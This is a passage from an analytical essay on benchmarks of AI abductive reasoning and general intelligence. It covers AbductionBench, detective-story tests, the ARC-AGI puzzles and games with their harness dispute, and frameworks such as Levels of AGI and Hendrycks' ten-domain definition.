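The broadest set of tests, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and everyday stories. Twenty-one datasets supply all the evidence at once, one reveals it in stages, and five provide it in response to the model's queries. The team tested eight language models on 50 cases from each dataset.

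None of the eight models is a leading company's strongest. The best known are GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, both cheaper versions, and four are small enough to run on the researchers' own machines. The averages below include these small models, so they are a poor guide to what the best AI can do. The comparison between the two kinds of task is more useful. The table also includes GPT-5.4's results from the April survey. Many of the survey's authors also worked on AbductionBench.

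| Dataset | Systems | Selection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART (short stories) | AbductionBench average | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE (everyday causes) | AbductionBench average | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| ART | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 94.0% |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis, right disease among the top three) | GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

The two generation scores for ART are so far apart mainly because they measure different things. In AbductionBench, a judge model compares each explanation with a single reference answer. If a model suggested that Alec had forgotten to take off a wristwatch, the judge could mark it wrong because the reference answer is the ringing phone, even though the wristwatch would also explain both observations. The 94% in the survey is the share of GPT-5.4's explanations that counted as valid responses to the task, which is a lenient standard. A more informative result is that GPT-5.4's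 explanations beat the human-written ones in 71.3% of direct comparisons.

So the drop from 84.5% to 38.2% greatly overstates how much harder generation is. The diagnosis results are better evidence, because each patient in the dataset has a particular disease, which leaves less room for equally good alternatives. GPT-5.4 almost always put the right disease in its top three when it had a list to rank, but only 63% of the time when it had to name the diseases itself.

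Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that can choose between options but can't write an explanation. It scored 86.7% on ART selection, above the average for the language models. A high score on short two-option questions is therefore very little evidence that a system can generate hypotheses. Jev did much worse on longer cases with many clues.

Telling models to write out their reasoning helped when they had to derive the explanation step by step from several premises. It raised one small model's score on a logic dataset from 13.3% to 68.0%. But it often hurt when the task was to propose an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on explaining results in materials science fell from 76.7% to 64.7%, although the judge again had only one reference answer.

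### Detective stories

*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) is a much harder test of selection. It contains 191 mysteries from a puzzle website, each about 1,200 words long and usually with four or five possible answers. People solved 47% on their first attempt, with an average of nearly 2,000 people trying each mystery. The ten best solvers got 80% to 90% right, and guessing gets about 24%. GPT-4 solved 38% when it reasoned step by step.

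Gemini-3.8-Flash has the best score on AbductionBench, 73.3%. Because the benchmark has only 50 mysteries, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 61% to 86%, so the model is clearly better than the average visitor to the website but may or may not match the top ten. GPT-5.4 got 42.9% in the April survey, where it had to answer directly.

These results should be treated with caution because the mysteries have been online for years, and models may have read some of the solutions. Some of the puzzles may also be badly constructed. When Del and Fishel gave GPT-4 the mystery writer's explanation of each solution, it still chose the official answer only 83% of the time.

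*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which the evidence arrives bit by bit and players answer open questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of a human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of the improvement came with the switch to reasoning models. The models did worse on longer cases, but reasoning models had an advantage early in a case, when there was little evidence.

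This is some of the best evidence against the critics, because the models had no list of answers to choose from and were compared with people on the same cases. It doesn't show how well the models abandon a theory that no longer fits, which AbductionBench measured directly.

### When the evidence arrives in stages

The staged cases in AbductionBench are about cyberattacks. The model reads 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a group of hackers over four to six turns, and after each turn it has to name the group. It can see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

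In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model gave the same name at every turn. The accuracy figures imply that about 326 of the runs began with a wrong answer, and only seven of those ended with the right one. Two runs went from right to wrong. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, rose from 40% on the first turn to 44% on the last.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. Anchoring is probably part of the cause, but a model that has never learned much about an obscure group can't switch to the right name, even if it readily changes its answer. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of its runs and was never right. The evidence also starts with the group's profile and motives, so the first turn may be the most informative. Since no people took the test, we don't know how often a security analyst would have revised the first guess.

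The models also did badly on the five datasets where they had to gather evidence themselves. In four, they had to reach a diagnosis by questioning a simulated patient or examiner, or by looking up a patient's answers. In the fifth, they had to find a fault in a cloud computing system using diagnostic tools. The best score on any of the diagnosis tasks was 58%. The best score on the cloud faults was 10%, and four models solved none.

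The questions generally got worse as a case went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last step measured, partly because easy cases ended early and left the hard ones. Models reached the right answer 39.7% of the time when their first question was relevant, compared with 16.6% otherwise. But a model that understands the case will tend to do well at both, so this doesn't show that better opening questions would lead to more right answers.

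The main weakness of these results is that the researchers switched off the models' native reasoning in all the staged and on-request tasks, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can't be switched off. They also ran each case only once. Reasoning models made a large difference in Leelawat and Griffin's detective game, so turning reasoning off probably lowered the scores here too. The results show that cheap models are poor investigators when they use little or no reasoning, but they are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

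### What remains of the claim

The April survey concludes that abduction in language models "remains at an early stage". That judgment applies to the research as well as the models. Salimi and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed definition of abduction, that most benchmarks require a single answer to a fixed set of facts, and that accuracy doesn't show whether a model reached its answer by reasoning. Their own tests include no model newer than GPT-5.4.

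They also collected results from three earlier studies that tested models on several kinds of reasoning. The median accuracy was 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The tests differ in difficulty, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it counts somewhat against the view that machine learning can only do induction.

The lack of a definition can greatly affect scores. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) included problems like this one: everything white was in the bag, and these balls are white. It follows that the balls were in the bag, but being in the bag doesn't explain why they are white, so the correct response is that no good explanation is available. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got none of the 108 problems of this type right. Many people would probably make the same mistake, which has little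 to do with whether they can work out why a street is wet.

Machines can do at least some abduction, so the claim that they can't is false if taken literally. Models choose between everyday explanations about as well as people do, and they can also produce explanations without being given a list of options. GPT-5.4's explanations of ART stories usually beat the human-written ones, and models reached the top 5% of human players in an open-ended detective game. Training can improve the skill. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on a mixture of generation and selection problems, and the models improved on tasks outside the training set too.

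The results also count against Floridi and colleagues' prediction that models will fail in situations unlike their training text. UNcommonsense is a dataset of unlikely outcomes that need an unusual explanation. GPT-5.4's explanations beat crowd workers' 84% of the time. A critic could reply that unlikely events are common in fiction, and that the dataset was public before OpenAI trained the model.

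Nobody has shown in these tests that a machine can reliably run an investigation from start to finish, asking for the right evidence and dropping a theory when it stops fitting. Larson could fairly say that detectives and doctors do this, and that choosing between two sentences about Alec is a very different task. But this narrower claim is about reliability, and a strong model with its reasoning switched on could disprove it. It gives no reason to think that machines can't do abduction.

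These benchmarks also mostly score models against answers that somebody already had. They can't show that a model can think of an explanation that is new to everyone, which is what Peirce valued most in abduction. New results in mathematics and science are better evidence on that question.

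## Tests of learning in unfamiliar environments

Another way to stop a model from relying on familiar answers is to test it on newly invented tasks. Chollet, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible, has been building such tests since 2019.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system unlimited practice. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, which suggests that they could learn other things too, but a program can play chess well without being able to learn anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

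He also gave a formula. Without its weights and averages, each task contributes

GD / (P + E)

where GD is how much of the solution the practice examples leave the system to work out, P is what it already knew about the task, and E is what it has to learn from experience. All three are amounts of information, relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose GD is 0.6 and P is 0.1. A system that needs an E of 0.2 gets 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a system that needs 0.5 gets 1. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet's tests are a practical substitute. They use only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, which psychologists think children have very early. They avoid words and cultural symbols.

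*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. His definition suits the dispute about superintelligence well, because critics mainly complain that machines fail when their training gives them nothing to copy.

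### Grid puzzles

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles about coloured grids. The following invented puzzle has the same form. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
     Example 1               Example 2               Test
 input     output        input     output        input     output
2 2 0 0   5 5 0 0       0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0       0 6 6 6
2 0 0 0   5 0 0 0       7 0 3 3   0 0 7 7       0 0 6 0      ?
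0 0 0 5   0 0 0 0       0 0 3 3   0 0 7 7       0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0       1 0 0 0
```

A rule that fits both examples is that the larger shape takes the colour of the single cell, which then disappears. The first example also fits two other rules, that 2 always becomes 5 and that the shape on the left takes the colour of whatever is on the right, but the second example rules these out. The answer to the test therefore has 1s in place of the 6s, and a 0 in the bottom left corner. Solving the puzzle takes abduction to find the rule and deduction to apply it, so a system that solves many such puzzles is doing both in some form.

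Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. Every puzzle has a different rule, and a solver gets two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. The low scores before o3 support the critics' view of the language models of the time, but not of reasoning models.

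ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles often combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each one instead of 30 seconds. When ARC Prize (2025) announced the results of that year's contest, the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026.

These later scores are less convincing than o3's jump. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3, they gave it grids of plain numbers and didn't mention the test or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the test's colour code, so it must have seen a lot of ARC material in training. A company can also have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. Chollet and colleagues think that familiarity has raised the scores, but they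 can't tell by how much or whether any company intended it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The model is told that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves.

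ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 110 are private. In one, code-named cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern at the top left. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it.

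The score depends on the number of actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model takes, the model gets about

(h / a)²

for completing the level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Only actions in the game count, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

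The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The median is still a demanding standard because it excludes people who didn't finish the level. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore much better than an ordinary person's, and a model that scores 40% may be fairly close to ordinary human performance.

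### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
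| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The launch scores were dismal. A model could average 0.5% across the 13 games by completing just one level, the first of a five-level game, at human efficiency. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, explains what went wrong. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered both rotating and painting by its sixth action, but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. In a third game, Opus completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, kept the theory, and got stuck on the second level.

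These are failures to find a good explanation or to drop a bad one, as Larson would have predicted. But Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol usually understood how a game worked and failed later, when it had to plan many steps ahead.

The progress is limited to the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores on all three tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
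|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Inkling 2 Small almost matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the first test but can hardly play the games. A model that is good at finding a rule in a few examples may not be good at choosing what to try next. The results page doesn't list the harness used for each score, so some of the gap may come from differences in harness.

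### The harness dispute

In July, OpenAI objected to the way ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most 42 past grids. The model had to work out the game again at every move, with only brief notes to help.

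OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Since the model was the same, its earlier score partly reflected the loss of this information.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness made for the test or containing knowledge of it, but allows general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about custom harnesses, because one from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

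ARC Prize now reports results both from its standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and from the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's features to preserve reasoning and summarise long histories. Astra's results show how much difference this makes (costs are rounded):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
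|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6.

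For comparing models with people, though, the adapter is fairer. Human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and a fair test would not erase that memory. The adapter also contains no hints about the games. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions and for testing how well a model decides what to write down.

### Fewer actions, at a higher price

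With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

The comparison favours Astra in one respect. ARC Prize paid its human testers $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves. They also had a time limit, so pressing a key to see what happened was often more sensible than thinking first. Like the testers, Astra wasn't told how the scoring worked, but it could reason at length before every move. People would probably use fewer actions if they were charged for each one.

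Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 per game, plus the $5 for finishing. Astra is therefore efficient only in the one resource that the test counts. Its cost is a weak argument against machines in the long run, though, because the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall quickly.

Chollet's formula also includes prior knowledge, which makes Astra's score harder to interpret. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra learned from a vast amount of text and code, surely including descriptions of many video games. Its low action counts show that it needs little experience *within* a new game, but they don't show that it is an efficient learner over its whole history. Efficiency within a new game matters more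 for the question of what machines can do, because a machine that can solve new problems is useful however much it learned beforehand.

### The notation Astra wrote for itself

On the standard harness, Astra had to choose what to remember, and it invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game about adjusting the lengths of coloured pieces, it wrote the plan `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where the first step means lengthening the piece of colour 8 to three units. In another game it wrote `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes listed which cell to click for each operation. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

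ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. *Schema* (2026) builds this method into its agents, which learn an unknown game by writing a program that models it.

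This counts against the argument that neither written rules nor learning from data can lead to general intelligence. Symbolic AI ran into trouble partly because people had to write all the rules. Astra acquired its abilities from data, but then wrote its own rules for a game that nobody had described to it. It guessed a rule from what it saw, used the rule to make a plan, and corrected the rule if the plan failed. This gives some support to the view that reasoning requires symbols, but not to the view that learning can't produce them.

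The notes are weaker evidence of what happens inside the model. They may leave out much of the reasoning behind each move, and the standard harness practically forces a model to write compactly, because its notes are nearly all it keeps. Astra also did far better with the adapter, which preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read.

The games also avoid most of the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Astra receives the whole grid again after each move, so it can check whether anything has moved. A game also has few enough rules to list completely, unlike the world Cyc's staff were trying to describe, in which cars get stolen and towed.

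### Practice on similar games

In July, a reader of Alberto's newsletter predicted that companies would beat ARC-AGI-3 by creating many similar games and training models on them, and that the result would show nothing about the models' ability to handle real novelty. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* warns of the same danger. Chollet has long argued that enough training data can produce skill at a task without general intelligence, and companies have an obvious motive to train this way.

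The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and mostly gave them different mechanics. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. These precautions make it hard to memorise solutions, but training on thousands of other games could still teach a model general habits, such as trying every key once and looking for a target pattern.

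Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the contest for open-source systems with a score of 72.56%, using a specialised system that runs offline. Many general-purpose models score far lower, so a high score alone doesn't prove general ability.

But practice can't be the whole explanation for the leading models. GPT-5.6's public score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, without any further training. Before scores rose, Chollet had also said that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress toward AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April. Critics who accepted the test then need a good reason to reject it now, such as evidence that a company trained on similar games. A new kind of test would help show how much practice matters. GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on the first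 two tests but under 8% on the third, so its skill with grids carried over poorly. If today's best models also start near zero on the next format, their success on ARC-AGI-3 will look more like the result of practice.

### Closed worlds and the next test

The games are also closed worlds, as ARC Prize concedes. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. Researchers and managers, by contrast, often get misleading feedback, can't undo their mistakes, and disagree about what would count as success.

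Larson makes a similar complaint about all benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 answers part of it, because the model has to discover the goal for itself. But the goal is already set, so the model doesn't have to decide what it should be, as people do when they choose a research question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Chollet's tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The small models' results support that worry about the grid puzzles, and the games may be just as narrow.

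ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it held to that when Astra came close. It reasons that a test can show what a machine lacks, but passing it doesn't prove that the machine has abilities the test didn't cover. This reasoning could become an excuse for never accepting any result, but Chollet has given a stopping point. He said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

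By that standard, the gap has narrowed. Two people solved nearly all of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while eight of the ten people who tested each game may have failed at some ARC-AGI-3 games. Designers may be running out of tasks that are easy for almost everyone but hard for machines, at least among short on-screen puzzles.

For its next tests, ARC Prize is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Both would be harder to score, since an innovation has no answer key and a machine improving itself has no obvious human baseline. The tests would also serve a different purpose, because most people can learn a small game in ten minutes but very few could design a better AI system. Passing such a test might mean a machine was on its way to surpassing ordinary people, but a machine that failed might still be as capable as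 they are.

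## Checklists and capability profiles for general intelligence

A system could pass every test described so far and still lack an ability that nobody tested. Judging generality requires looking at many abilities together, and the two best-known announcements of AGI in September 2026 didn't do that.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026). The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

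Their other remarks don't help much. According to R&D World, Brockman had said earlier in the year that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked at the launch whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term more of a mission-level concept. Huang had already announced AGI once in 2026, using the term to mean an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* notes that he had also recently called the term effectively meaningless, and that his September post promoted Nvidia's chips.

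The AGI Society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is evidence about OpenAI's technology, but not about whether Astra is AGI.

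### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called Levels of AGI, which classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
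| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so the grid compares a system's English writing, for example, only with that of fluent, literate adults. Level 5 in the general column is superintelligence. The grid avoids a yes-or-no verdict on AGI and distinguishes a highly skilled specialist such as AlphaGo from a mediocre generalist such as the first ChatGPT.

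It is less clear how many tasks a general system has to do well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe Level 2 as performance at the 50th percentile "across most tasks", whereas *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the levels as minimum standards across tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th on the other 40 would reach Level 4 if it had to meet the standard on most tasks, but wouldn't even reach Level 2 if it had to meet it on all of them. Morris and colleagues also didn't fix a list of tasks, so two careful people could rate the same system very differently.

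Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two columns. A system that can do forty kinds of office work is much more general than a chess program, even if it falls short of "general". They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Nobody can place Astra on the grid with confidence. It surely does better than most skilled adults at mathematics. Business Standard reported that it also completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes for each, but that score doesn't show what percentage of people it outperforms. Astra is probably Competent at many kinds of desk work, but the published scores can't show whether it is Competent at most of them. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests don't cover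 the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a list of cognitive abilities on which to compare AI systems with people.

### Ten domains, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a wide variety of tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Each such group of tests points to a broad ability, such as working memory.

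Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each. A total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with limited flights | 0 | 7 |
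| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
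| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in another. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged". The low scores are also in areas where we wouldn't expect them in a person, since someone who is excellent at calculus can normally remember a conversation from that morning.

The score for memory storage is zero because present models have fixed weights. Developers compensate by supplying a very long text or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long texts require a lot of computation, overload the model's attention, and fail for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

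The total depends on many choices that could reasonably have been different, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be defensible. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that psychology doesn't settle how to adapt a human test for a machine, or whether it is enough for a system to do a task when prompted. Human tests also rely on an inference that GPT-5's profile shows is unsafe for machines. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so we can infer a lot about a person's untested abilities from a short memory test.

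Hendrycks and colleagues also don't report how actual people score. They describe 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all ten domains, so a typical graduate might well score lower. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that a system is 57% of the way to matching an ordinary educated adult.

Newer scores are hard to find. An August 2026 copy of the official website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still relies on the published scores. We can only roughly estimate Astra's score. The three points GPT-5 lost in on-the-spot reasoning were for finding hidden rules, some of them from simple feedback. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it would recover most of those points, but they provide little evidence about its hearing,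 speed or memory for films.

Memory storage matters most for Astra's total. If Astra still scores zero there, its total can't exceed 90%. One of the memory tasks is to recall an address from earlier in the day, which an agent that saves notes can do. Whether Astra deserves the points depends on whether saved notes count as memory. For facts such as addresses it seems fair to count them, since people also write addresses down. But notes are a much poorer substitute for the skill that someone gains over months in a job.

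### Whether to count the average or the weakest point

Adding up ten scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and offers a measure that penalises imbalance. It uses the generalised mean of the scores *s*ᵢ in *n* domains:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives low scores more influence. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very negative *p* only the lowest score matters. For a system with scores of 90% and 10%, the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means are 50%, 30% and 18%.

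| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure (average of Mₚ from *p* = −1 to 1) | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57%.)

The 24% figure is less meaningful than it looks because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million (0.0001%). Replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with 1% instead raises its overall score from 24% to about 36%, even though a test can hardly distinguish a memory score of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

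Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. That agreement was probably a coincidence, because GPT-5.6, whose weights were also fixed, scored 92.5% less than a year later.

The objection to averages is still valid, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept it. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. A human example is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He was plainly intelligent and still scored above average on an IQ test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

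The right measure depends on what we want to know. A system's weakest ability matters most if it has to do a whole job alone, because one missing ability can ruin the rest of the work. It matters much less if people or other programs can fill the gap. An intelligence explosion might need only outstanding ability in AI research, so the average and the minimum could both be misleading.

Neither measure fits the usual definition of AGI very well. If AGI has to match people on *all* cognitive tasks, the right measure is a system's lowest domain score. If *most* tasks are enough, we should count the domains in which a system reaches the human level. GPT-5 scored at least 7 out of 10 in only four of the ten domains, so it falls well short by that measure too.

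### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

A third approach is to name some difficult achievements in advance. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would succeed at eight or more by the end of 2027. The money will go to charity whoever wins, and the winner will choose where it goes.

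Ordinary adults might manage the first four tasks, the next two need an expert, and the last four are at the limit of human ability. The right-hand column is an informal assessment, since only a panel of judges can decide the bet.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Unclear. GPT-5 got one point out of four for visual working memory, which includes long videos |
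| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met. GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension |
| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding invented facts |
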